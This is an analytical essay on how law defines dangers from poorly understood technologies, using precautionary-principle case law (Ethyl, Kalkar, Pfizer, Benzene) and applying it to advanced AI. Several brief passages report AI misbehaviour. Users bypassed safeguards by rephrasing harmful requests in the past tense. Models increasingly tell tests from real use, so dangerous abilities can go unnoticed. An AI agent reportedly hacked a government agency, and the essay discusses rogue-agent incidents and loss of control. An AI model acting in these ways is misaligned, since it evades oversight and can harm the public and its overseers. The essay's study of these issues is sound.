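# How law treats poorly understood technological risks as dangers to the public

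## How law describes a danger and why poorly understood technology is hard to describe

Safety law limits activities that can injure people, and it is normally based on experience. Officials know how a boiler bursts or how a drug damages the liver, have some idea how often it happens, and set limits accordingly. But legislatures, regulators and courts must sometimes decide whether a new technology endangers the public before anyone can say how likely the harm is, or in some cases what the harm would be. Nuclear power, synthetic chemicals, genetic engineering and particle physics have each put governments in this position. The main current case is advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

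The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, a United Nations document of July 2026, states that officials need evidence to govern AI well, but that evidence may become clear only after it is too late to act. How a law handles this problem depends a good deal on its wording.

### The parts of a danger clause

Suppose a statute contains one operative sentence: *the minister may close any works that may endanger the public*. "Works" is an old word for an industrial plant. Any real law of this kind has to settle eight matters, and this invented one settles only some of them.

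| Part | Words in the clause | A tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | "any works" | plants that store more than 50 tonnes of chlorine |
| Harm | "endanger the public" | death or serious injury to people outside the fence |
| Causal link | "that … endanger" | injury from escaping gas, including gas that an intruder releases |
| Required likelihood | the second "may" | a chance above one in 100,000 a year |
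| Evidence standard | none | reasonable grounds to believe, on an inspector's written report |
| Decision-maker | "the minister" | the chief inspector |
| Power granted | "may close" | suspend operation for up to 28 days |
| Route of review | none | appeal to a tribunal within 14 days |

The word "may" occurs twice, with unrelated meanings. The first "may" lets the minister choose not to act. The second sets the required likelihood of harm close to zero, since even a bakery with a gas oven may endanger the public.

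The causal link becomes important when someone else's act comes between the works and the injury. If a thief steals explosives from a quarry and blows up a bridge, it may be unclear whether the quarry endangered the public. A drafter who wants the law to say that it did should write that explicitly. The same issue arises with AI, because many of the harms people fear from it would involve a malicious user.

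Required likelihood and evidence standard are easy to confuse. Required likelihood is how probable the harm must be, and the evidence standard is how strong the proof of that probability must be. An engineer may have excellent data showing that one plant has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding this year, while an anonymous letter writer alleges that the plant next door will probably explode soon. The invented clause doesn't specify which of the two the minister should close. Even the phrase "burden of proof" covers several choices. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) separates the strength of the evidence, the level of proof, the duty to persuade and the responsibility for paying for the analysis.

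The two blanks in the table make each other worse. The clause provides no route of review, so the owner of a closed works must rely on whatever general power the courts have to set aside unlawful decisions. A judge who takes the case then has little to test the minister's decision against, because the clause also sets no evidence standard.

Some parts of a legal description of a danger call for facts, and others call for a choice of values. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) summarises the work of the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who give five tasks to any regulator that works by risk. The regulator must define who or what is at risk, decide what level of risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and tie the categories to its powers and resources. Deciding what level of risk is tolerable is a choice of values that laboratory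 work cannot settle. One of Fry's examples is European meat inspection, where public health is at risk and inspectors measure that risk by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*. They can use this measure because microbiologists had already worked out which bacteria cause food poisoning.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

It matters which part of that earlier work is missing. Stirling traces the usual distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Under risk, people can estimate both the possible harms and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they may be able to list the harms but cannot reliably estimate the probabilities. When even the harms are unknown, the situation is called ignorance.

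A motor insurer deals in risk. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a simple formula from insurance for the total loss up to time $t$:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of accidents so far and $Z_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th accident. If a fleet of vans has three crashes a year on average, and the average crash costs £4,000, the insurer expects to pay £12,000 a year. With figures like these, a drafter can fill in every technical part of a danger clause, leaving only the political choice of how many crashes people will put up with.

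Somebody who buys a second-hand car with no service history faces uncertainty. The buyer can list what might fail, such as the brakes or the gearbox, but has no sound basis for estimating how likely each failure is. In the formula, the cost of each failure is fairly clear, but the rate of failure is missing. For a technology this poorly understood, Parliament can still write a likelihood of "one in 100,000 a year" into the clause, but nobody will be able to show whether a given works is above or below it.

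A family that bought a refrigerator in 1935 could worry about electric shocks but not about the ozone layer, because no scientist yet knew that the new coolants would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Stirling gives ozone depletion as a case of ignorance, alongside BSE ("mad cow disease") and chemicals that disrupt hormones. In those cases, regulators foresaw neither the mechanism nor the outcome. Lawmakers who are ignorant in this sense cannot describe the harm or what would cause it, so they cannot estimate its likelihood either. A 1935 law to protect the public from refrigerators would have dealt sensibly with wiring but missed the damage to the ozone layer.

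The refrigerator also shows that one machine can belong to more than one category, since it posed a measurable risk to the person who touched it and an unsuspected harm to everyone else. Stirling treats the categories as aids to thought, says that they usually occur together, and adds a fourth, ambiguity, for disputes over what should count as a harm.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Imagining a catastrophe can turn ignorance into uncertainty, because people can then describe the harm even if they don't know how likely it is. American law already requires some of this work on the second group. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place, and the 2024 exercise described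 a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The quoted instructions specify the attack and require an estimate of the losses, so the exercise details the harm but not its likelihood.

Legal and policy texts often use the word "risk" for all of these conditions. In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) examined 35 prominent sets of AI principles and some later documents, and found that nearly a third made risk central without adequately explaining how to measure it under uncertainty. He argues that the word covers two quite different practices, calculation and qualitative judgement reached through political and social dialogue. The choice between them determines which experts are consulted and what kinds of harm count.

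### Rules and standards

A drafter who knows what the danger is can describe it with either a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a ban on driving above 30 miles an hour, fixes the test in advance, usually with a number or a list. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves judgement to whoever applies it.

Most of the work on a rule comes before it takes effect, when somebody has to choose a number and defend it. After that, the rule is easy to apply, and people can tell whether they are obeying it. A standard takes less work to write but is harder to apply, because officials and judges have to work out its meaning case by case while everyone else guesses. Courts in the United States may hold a criminal prohibition void for vagueness under the Constitution if it is too unclear to tell people what it forbids.

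Rules fail differently, because a fixed limit can cover the wrong plants. The 50-tonne limit in the table exempts a plant with 49 tonnes of chlorine next to a school but covers one with 51 tonnes in a desert. An owner can also avoid the limit by splitting a large stock between two sites. A standard such as "unreasonable danger" covers the plant by the school and exempts the one in the desert, provided the official applying it is competent and honest.

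Poor knowledge of a danger makes it harder to write a rule, because regulators need a basis for the number the rule sets. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, cites the figure that experts agreed on for aircraft, $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion. No major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. Current AI standards deal almost entirely with how a company should build and manage a system, and don't specify what the finished system must demonstrably be able to do.

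Drafters who cannot measure a danger directly can use a measure of something that tends to accompany it. AI law has mostly used computation. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. It has the advantages of a rule, since a developer can add up the operations and tell whether the duty applies. Its weakness is that the number of operations is only a proxy for the danger.

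Budish thinks the demand for bright-line rules is a mistake. Programmers need instructions that a machine can execute, and when policymakers try to provide them, the law ends up serving the technology. He prefers flexible, qualitative governance because AI systems change over time and behave differently in different places, though he concedes that this makes the law less predictable. How much that matters depends on the legal power involved. A duty to report incidents can rest on a loose standard because a needless report does little harm, but a company's owners have a stronger claim to know in advance what would trigger a power to close it.

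### Public safety, public interest and national security

The invented clause protects "the public" but leaves open how to classify the danger. A statute can treat it as a matter of public safety, the public interest or national security. Details vary by country, but the choice has fairly consistent effects on who acts, what they must disclose and how closely a court will review their decisions.

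Inspectorates and product regulators ordinarily act on grounds of public safety. The agency has to identify a threat to life or health, it usually publishes its reasons and much of its evidence, and a court can review whether that evidence supports the finding. Sometimes a government lawyer goes directly to a judge instead. Both routes were in use against AI companies by early October 2026, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's news digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible safety risks in their products. Florida's attorney-general had asked for a temporary injunction to halt the development of ChatGPT, as part of a lawsuit alleging deceptive and unfair practices. To get the injunction, the attorney-general has to persuade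 a judge, and OpenAI can respond to the request.

The public interest is a wider idea that lets the decision-maker weigh danger against jobs, competition, national industry or anything else the statute allows. The US Communications Act of 1934, for instance, has a federal commission license broadcasters according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Ministers and commissions typically hold such powers. They generally have to give reasons, but they need not prove a danger, because danger is only one of the factors they weigh. Courts mostly check that the process was fair and the result rational, and are reluctant to reweigh the factors themselves.

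When a danger is treated as a matter of national security, the decision moves to the centre of the executive and the intelligence services, and much of the evidence stays secret. American administrative law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the usual duty to publish proposed rules for comment, and the freedom-of-information statute exempts properly classified material. Judges tend to accept the government's view of whether a threat exists, reasoning that ministers have the intelligence and answer politically for the outcome. The US government used this framing for AI in 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. The government then asked OpenAI to limit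 the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what the model could do.

The same incident can fit any of the labels. The Australian government wants AI companies to report "rogue-agent" incidents, in which an AI system acting on its own does something it should not. Companies would report to the organisation affected and to the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber-security agency. A consumer-safety regulator receiving the same reports would probably publish more of them. Any government short of proof has an incentive to use the national security label, because it then has to show the least proof in public.

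### Why advanced AI fits badly

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the fullest official survey of the science. More than 100 experts helped to write it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and draws on evidence published before December 2025. Its findings raise problems for nearly every part of the clause.

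An engineer can use a chemical works' drawings to identify a valve that might stick, but nobody specifies the behaviour of a general-purpose AI model in that way. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of data, and an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of internal values to improve its outputs. The training target captures only part of what the developers want, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Safeguards that work in one setting can fail in another. For example, users have bypassed them by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. The Report concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

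Nuclear engineers have a method for estimating the probability of a disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used it. Analysts start with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, give each failure a probability, and combine them. If a disaster requires two independent pumps to fail, and each fails once in a thousand attempts, the chance of both failing together is one in a million. This method requires a list of the parts and the ways they can fail, and no such list exists for general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul nonetheless call for risk assessments, and largely leave the method open.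 The code of practice under the EU Act asks for "state of the art" methods, but experts do not agree on what those are.

The harm and its likelihood are even harder to describe, because there are no accident statistics for the gravest harms. There is good evidence of some present harms, including those from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for dangers that depend on future abilities, the Report relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Testing only partly fills this gap, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Developers also keep much of what they learn inside the company, so a regulator that needs "reasonable grounds" may have to get them from the firm it is considering restricting.

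Carpenter and colleagues go further and argue that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, lies beyond uncertainty because analysts cannot list what might go wrong. They contrast it with a new drug. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so the only open question is how often the drug causes it. The contrast is fair, but the claim is too sweeping for legal purposes, because a statute can name dangers that are already widely recognized, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The word "ignorance" fits the dangers nobody has listed yet, and perhaps the details of the known ones, such as what a weapon designed with AI would look like and how somebody would use it.

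Another difficulty is that the abilities of the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years, according to the Report. Compute thresholds, for example, count training operations, so they miss the capability that developers have learned to add by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The Report has trouble keeping up too. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had to issue an update to the previous edition between annual volumes. After the 2026 edition's cutoff for evidence, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* calls it the first known case of a rogue AI attacking a government agency, so the Report's writers could have had no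 data on such an attack.

Experts disagree most about loss of control, which the Report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some researchers think human extinction is a plausible result. Others find such outcomes implausible because they think either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that people monitoring it would notice and step in. The Report judged that the systems of its time could not cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ways.

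Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Report, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies are not fully independent sources. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. A sceptic could accept this and still think catastrophe very unlikely. Whether the lack of a guarantee is a reason to act is a question for law and politics. The Report calls this problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while waiting may leave society exposed.

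### Six views and three questions

Lawmakers, judges and scholars have answered the dilemma in six main ways, each focusing on a different part of the clause. Supporters of the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protective action, ask for less proof before the state may step in. Their opponents want an agency to demonstrate a significant risk before it regulates at all. Several recent AI statutes and bills specify the harm, defining catastrophe by its size. Other bills specify the technology, and would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, along with the precursors that might lead to it. Advocates of emergency powers accept a loose description of the danger and give a minister or agency wide authority to intervene when it appears. Others think legislatures should write no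 special clause for unknown dangers and should leave them to the courts.

These camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether anyone can define such a danger clearly enough for officials to apply the definition and companies to obey it. The second is who may declare that the danger exists, and on what evidence. The third is whether it is worse to restrict something harmless or to allow something harmful, and whether the law can correct the mistake afterwards.

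## The case for acting before the danger is proved

Supporters of the precautionary principle want the law to act before a danger is proved. They argue that some harms are irreversible, such as a pollutant that stays in groundwater or bacteria that stay resistant to a drug. Conclusive proof often comes only after such harm has occurred, so a law that waits for proof would act too late to prevent it. Many supporters also think a company should have to show that its new technology is safe, since it profits from the technology and usually knows the most about it. Lawyers call this reversing the burden of proof, and it is the most disputed part of the view.

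The idea entered law through pollution control. Stirling traces it from the first international environmental programmes of the 1970s to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, "principle of foresight") of German environmental policy in the 1980s, and from there into treaties and European Community law. The industries it affected strongly resisted it, especially in the United States.

### What Principle 15 asks of governments

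Most states have accepted the version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

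Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is narrower than its reputation suggests. It only stops governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action. A government that declines to act because the measure would cost too much, or because the damage would be slight and temporary, has not broken it. The principle doesn't require a ban, and a monitoring programme might satisfy it. Nor does it shift the burden of proof to industry.

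Critics complain that the threshold for "serious" harm is unclear. Stirling replies that "proportionality" and other general legal principles are just as unclear, and that lawyers apply those too through more detailed methods. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is needed before acting. Principle 15 establishes only that full certainty is not required, so judges have had to work out the minimum from particular statutes.

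### How much proof "endanger" requires

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more efficiently, and by the mid-1970s about 90 per cent of the country's petrol contained it. The lead industry did not seriously dispute that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that people absorb it from the air, or that cars put most of it there. But people also take in lead from food, and some small children eat flaking lead paint, so researchers could hardly isolate the effect of exhaust fumes on anyone's health.

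The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency found that lead from exhausts presented "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of gasoline to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years. Lead manufacturers and refiners sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A panel ruled for them in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), requiring a factual showing that exhaust lead made a measurable contribution to a significant health hazard. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976).

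The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it. He also compared the clause with another section of the Act, under which the agency could list a pollutant only if it had an "adverse effect" on health. That wording suggested that Congress would have explicitly required actual harm in the "will endanger" clause if it had meant to.

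Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that the harm must at least be probable. The majority refused to set a minimum probability, because both a small risk of great harm and a large risk of small harm can endanger the public. For example, a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 20 deaths both amount to ten expected deaths, although only the second is close to "probable".

Wright then explained why certainty about lead would come too late. "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation," he wrote. The feared effects might take a lifetime of exposure to appear, and cars had emitted lead at then-current levels for 20 years at most. Everybody breathed it, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Nor could they ethically get results sooner by giving volunteers harmful doses.

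The majority also let the agency add exposures together. Suppose lead from the air adds 30 micrograms per 100 grams to a child's blood, and lead from food adds another 30. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but symptoms of poisoning may appear at 60. If the agency had to show that each source was dangerous by itself, it could rarely regulate any of them.

The D.C. Circuit did not allow the agency to act on "hunches or wild guesses". The agency had to consider the available science and give reasons that a court could check. Doctors had long known what lead does to the body, so the doubt was about how much of the damage came from cars, which is a much smaller unknown than whether a substance can hurt anyone at all. Even so, four of the nine judges dissented. *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, took the close vote as a sign of how hard judges find it to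 review decisions about the future. In the Benzene case in 1980, the Supreme Court required more of a different agency under a different statute.

### How much danger may remain

German judges faced the opposite case, in which the government wanted to permit a dangerous technology. In December 1972 officials issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, mainly as plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. German law allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" against damage. An administrative appeal court thought this standard too vague for such a consequential decision, and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether parliament should have set firmer criteria itself.

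In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges upheld the clause. They thought that open wording protected people better than a fixed number would, because the duty grows stricter as knowledge improves. They compared three formulas that a legislature might use:

- "Generally recognized technical rules" are easy to apply, since an official need only find out what most practising engineers think, but they lag behind the technology.
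- "State of the art" does not depend on general acceptance, which makes it more current and harder for a court to establish.
- "Existing scientific knowledge" goes further still, and this was the formula in the nuclear statute.

The Federal Constitutional Court adopted a sliding scale for the amount of danger allowed, much like the American one. It required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, with a stricter limit where the consequences would be worse, but it did not require a probability of zero.

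German lawyers commonly describe the resulting scheme in three tiers. A danger is harm likely enough that the state must avert it. A risk is a less likely harm, against which the operator must still take precautions. Residual risk, or *Restrisiko*, is what remains after all required precautions, and the public has to live with it. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, finds only two classes in the judgment itself, risks the state must prevent and residual risks people must tolerate. On either reading, the lower boundary is the important one because a neighbour has no legal claim against a residual risk. The Federal Constitutional Court placed that boundary at the limits of "practical reason", a phrase that gives officials wide discretion. According to Rybski, the concept has been controversial, but the court has applied it consistently ever since.

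The judges declined to predict whether breeder reactors would turn out to be useful or harmful. They said that no legal criteria existed for such a forecast and that parliament bore the political responsibility for it. Parliament also had to review its decision if circumstances changed. Kersten describes such a review after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when German legislators set a closing date for every nuclear plant in the country, shutting eight at once and giving the last three until the end of 2022. The government's ethics commission acknowledged that the risks themselves had not changed but that people's perception of them had, partly because the accident had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. Kersten finds it paradoxical that the plants were too risky to keep and yet acceptable for another decade. His example suggests that "practical reason" changes with public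 opinion as well as with engineering.

### Where precaution becomes conjecture

In a case about animal feed, a European court said how weak the evidence could be before precaution became guesswork, which neither of these courts had to do. For years, farmers had given livestock small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, banned four of these drugs. The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, leaving doctors with fewer drugs that worked.

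EU ministers banned four livestock antibiotics while the science was still incomplete. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that Denmark had already banned one of them, virginiamycin, although Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotic on people. The EU's scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It said that a full assessment would have to wait for figures, which nobody had, on how much resistance passes from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied that it added nothing. The ministers still imposed the EU ban. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul it.

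Pfizer lost its challenge to the ban on antibiotic additives. The judges held that the authorities could act without conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious it was, but could not base a preventive measure on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". According to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a risk involves some probability of harm, and an authority may not aim for "zero risk".

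Between those limits, the court required two steps. Scientists must first assess the risk as thoroughly as time allows, and their advice must be excellent, independent and transparent. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. They may reject the scientists' conclusions, but only with reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The judges left the final choice to politicians because expert committees have no democratic legitimacy.

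The argument rested largely on the fact that resistance is virtually permanent once it has developed. The ministers could therefore protect a drug that doctors hardly used yet. Three studies supported a link between the feed and resistance in people. The judges said that making the authorities wait until patients fell ill would defeat the purpose of the precautionary principle.

The court applied its own procedure less strictly than its language implies. The committee had never given a proper opinion on the rat study, and the judges excused this as exceptional. Segnana notes that in a companion case they upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although nobody had consulted the committee about it.

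Lawyers have since also tried to use the principle to challenge measures that they think protect people too little. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* finds that the EU court has relied on quantitative thresholds in challenges to regulatory acts. The article accepts this approach as legally sound but argues that it overlooks the nature of the principle, which matters most where quantitative data are missing.

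### What waiting is worth

A simple example shows why irreversibility deserves special treatment. Suppose that a new pesticide is as likely to be harmful as harmless. If it is harmless, it will bring a net benefit of £10 million a year for ten years. If it is harmful, it will do £10 million of net damage a year for the same period. The expected value of permitting it for good, in millions of pounds, is

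$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 100 = 0$$

A permanent ban is also worth zero, so a regulator who must choose once and for all has no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose that a study will reveal the truth within a year. If the regulator waits for it, a harmless pesticide loses one year of benefits and a harmful one never reaches the market:

$$0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 0 = 45$$

Waiting is worth £45 million, but so far this shows only that learning is valuable. If the damage stops when the pesticide is withdrawn from sale, the regulator can permit it now and withdraw it after one bad year, which is also worth £45 million ($0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$).

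Waiting is worth more than permitting the pesticide now if the regulator cannot stop the damage. If the pesticide seeps into groundwater during the first year and does the full £100 million of damage whatever happens next, permitting it now is again worth zero, while waiting is still worth £45 million. Economists call the difference an option value, because the regulator who waits can still choose whether to permit the pesticide.

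More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the product is harmless, $b$ the benefit lost by waiting, and $L$ the irreversible loss. If the study is reliable, waiting beats immediate permission when

$$(1-p)L > pb$$

In the example, 50 is greater than 5. The result depends heavily on how well the study detects harm. If it missed 40 per cent of harmful pesticides, waiting would be worth $0.5 \times 90 - 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 25$. If only widespread use could reveal the harm, the regulator would learn nothing from a year's delay, so the delay would have no option value.

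The antibiotics ban fits this reasoning fairly well. Its preamble described it as an interim measure that the authorities could reconsider after further investigation. A temporary ban with no research behind it would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

### Whether the principle forbids everything

Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when people die waiting for a vaccine. This is the basis of the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong version of the principle forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. But permitting a new pesticide may poison wells, banning it may ruin harvests, and doing nothing leaves farmers with the old pesticide, which may be worse. Applied consistently, the strong version forbids all three. Sunstein argues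 that people still find it helpful because they notice some risks and overlook others.

For example, in the 1980s and 1990s American refiners replaced the lead in petrol with an additive called MTBE, which was cheap and reduced smog. McGarity's *MTBE* reports that by the end of the 1990s the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country.

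Congress had partly anticipated this kind of problem. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could not prohibit an additive until it had found that the likely replacement would endanger the public less. The majority in *Ethyl* observed that this requirement did not apply on its face, because the agency was limiting lead rather than prohibiting it. McGarity counts five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented the MTBE crisis or made it much smaller. The episode supports Sunstein's claim that precautions carry their own risks, but it is also a reason to examine the replacement as suspiciously as the original.

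Stirling defends the principle along those lines. He says that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and that it requires more careful reasoning about what to do, which need not lead to a ban. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes much of the principle's original appeal, which was that regulators could use it to decide which option to favour.

Sunstein himself kept a narrower principle for catastrophes, which Beyleveld and Brownsword quote from his *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*. Under this principle, regulators who cannot estimate probabilities should compare the worst outcome of each option. If one is much worse than the other, and avoiding it is not "extraordinarily burdensome", they should avoid it. They should not try to avoid it if the worst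 outcomes are similar and avoidance is extraordinarily burdensome.

Those instructions leave out the hardest case, in which one outcome is far worse and preventing it is also extraordinarily burdensome. People who would stop AI development to prevent a catastrophe are usually describing that case, at least if the benefits of AI are as large as its developers expect.

The legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword accept much of the criticism. They point out that uncertainty by itself adds nothing to the case for a restriction. If regulators would permit mobile phones even if they knew that the phones caused headaches, they have no reason to ban them when experts merely disagree about the headaches, unless the phones might cause something worse.

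Their own principle covers what they call extreme uncertainty, where experts can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between zero and one. A regulator then cannot weigh risks against benefits, but can still judge whether it would be worse to restrict something harmless or to permit something harmful, and avoid the worse mistake. They illustrate this with the Icelandic volcano that disrupted air travel in 2010, though they concede that experts knew something about the hazard. If nobody had known whether the ash could bring down an aircraft, grounding flights would still have been rational, because a crash is worse than needless disruption.

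The same method can also lead a regulator to permit a project. In another example from Beyleveld and Brownsword, a project has a 30 to 70 per cent chance of gaining €10,000 and a 5 to 20 per cent chance of losing €20,000, and nobody knows where in those ranges the true probabilities lie. Wrongly rejecting the project means forgoing an expected gain of up to €7,000, while wrongly accepting it means an expected loss of up to €4,000. They conclude that the regulator should accept it.

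Their principle is weak because it is so easily triggered. Somebody can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, and often another catastrophe that the technology might have prevented. Wrongly restricting the technology and wrongly allowing it then both look terrible, and the principle can't be used to choose between them. The *Pfizer* judges avoided this problem by requiring some scientific support before anyone compares outcomes. That requirement excludes wild speculation, but it might also exclude a real danger that scientists have not yet studied.

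### Who has to show that AI is safe

Precautionary arguments about AI from 2025 and 2026 vary in strength. The UN panel's warning about late evidence resembles what Judge Wright wrote about lead, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives equal weight to the drawbacks of hasty measures. The US government's order restricting two Anthropic models was precautionary in practice, since the stated concern was what the models could do.

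Campaigners against artificial superintelligence make the strongest version of this case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on its development until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This reverses the burden of proof completely. Bills now before legislatures would put a ban into law.

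The older cases only partly support going that far. In *Ethyl* and *Pfizer*, the public authority still had to justify its restriction, though it did not need full proof. The Kalkar applicant carried a burden, but could meet it by taking every precaution that current science made necessary, without proving that an accident was impossible. Beyleveld and Brownsword would let regulators place the burden of justification on opponents of a precautionary measure when some experts think the technology could be catastrophic or endanger the human species. Advanced AI meets that test because some researchers regard extinction as a plausible result.

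The wording of the legal burden would matter a great deal. As long as computer scientists cannot give robust assurances about how an AI system will behave, a duty to prove safety would in effect be a ban of unknown length. A duty on the Kalkar model would let development continue and leave the public to bear the residual risk. The EU's code of practice is closer to the Kalkar model, since it calls for "state of the art" methods. The German judges had warned, in a case about reactors, that courts find this standard hard to apply.

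## The case for requiring evidence of a significant risk first

The opposing view is that the state should have to show that a danger is significant before it restricts anyone. Restrictions are coercive because courts can fine or close a firm that disobeys, so supporters of this view think the firm deserves a reason that someone can check. If an agency only has to say that a product might be harmful, there is no specific claim for the maker to disprove or a judge to test.

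Supporters also point out that people can imagine endless ways a new material or computer program might kill someone, so an agency that acts on possibilities must either restrict nearly everything or pick its targets for reasons it never has to state. Restrictions also do harm by preventing benefits, though this harm is harder to see. Delaying a good drug by two years can kill patients just as approving a bad one can, but only the families of patients poisoned by a bad drug know whom to sue.

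American judges turned this view into legal tests, mainly in two cases about chemicals that everybody agreed were dangerous at some dose.

### The Benzene case

Benzene is found in petrol, and manufacturers use it to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. By 1948 doctors had strong evidence that high concentrations cause serious blood disorders. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, set a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. Later studies showed that benzene also causes leukaemia, at least at high exposures, and in 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

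OSHA had little direct evidence about exposures between those two levels. In one study of 594 workers, the Dow Chemical Company found three leukaemia deaths when it would have expected 0.2, and the three men had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. But they had probably handled other suspect chemicals too, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. OSHA therefore relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. It presumed that no exposure was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as the industry could achieve and afford. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. The new limit would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers.

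The US Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) rejected OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but not a majority of the court. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, because people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. The Secretary therefore had to find that a workplace presented a significant risk of harm before tightening the rules for it. This put the burden on OSHA to show that such a risk was more likely than not at the existing limit of 10 ppm, rather than on the industry to show that 10 ppm was safe.

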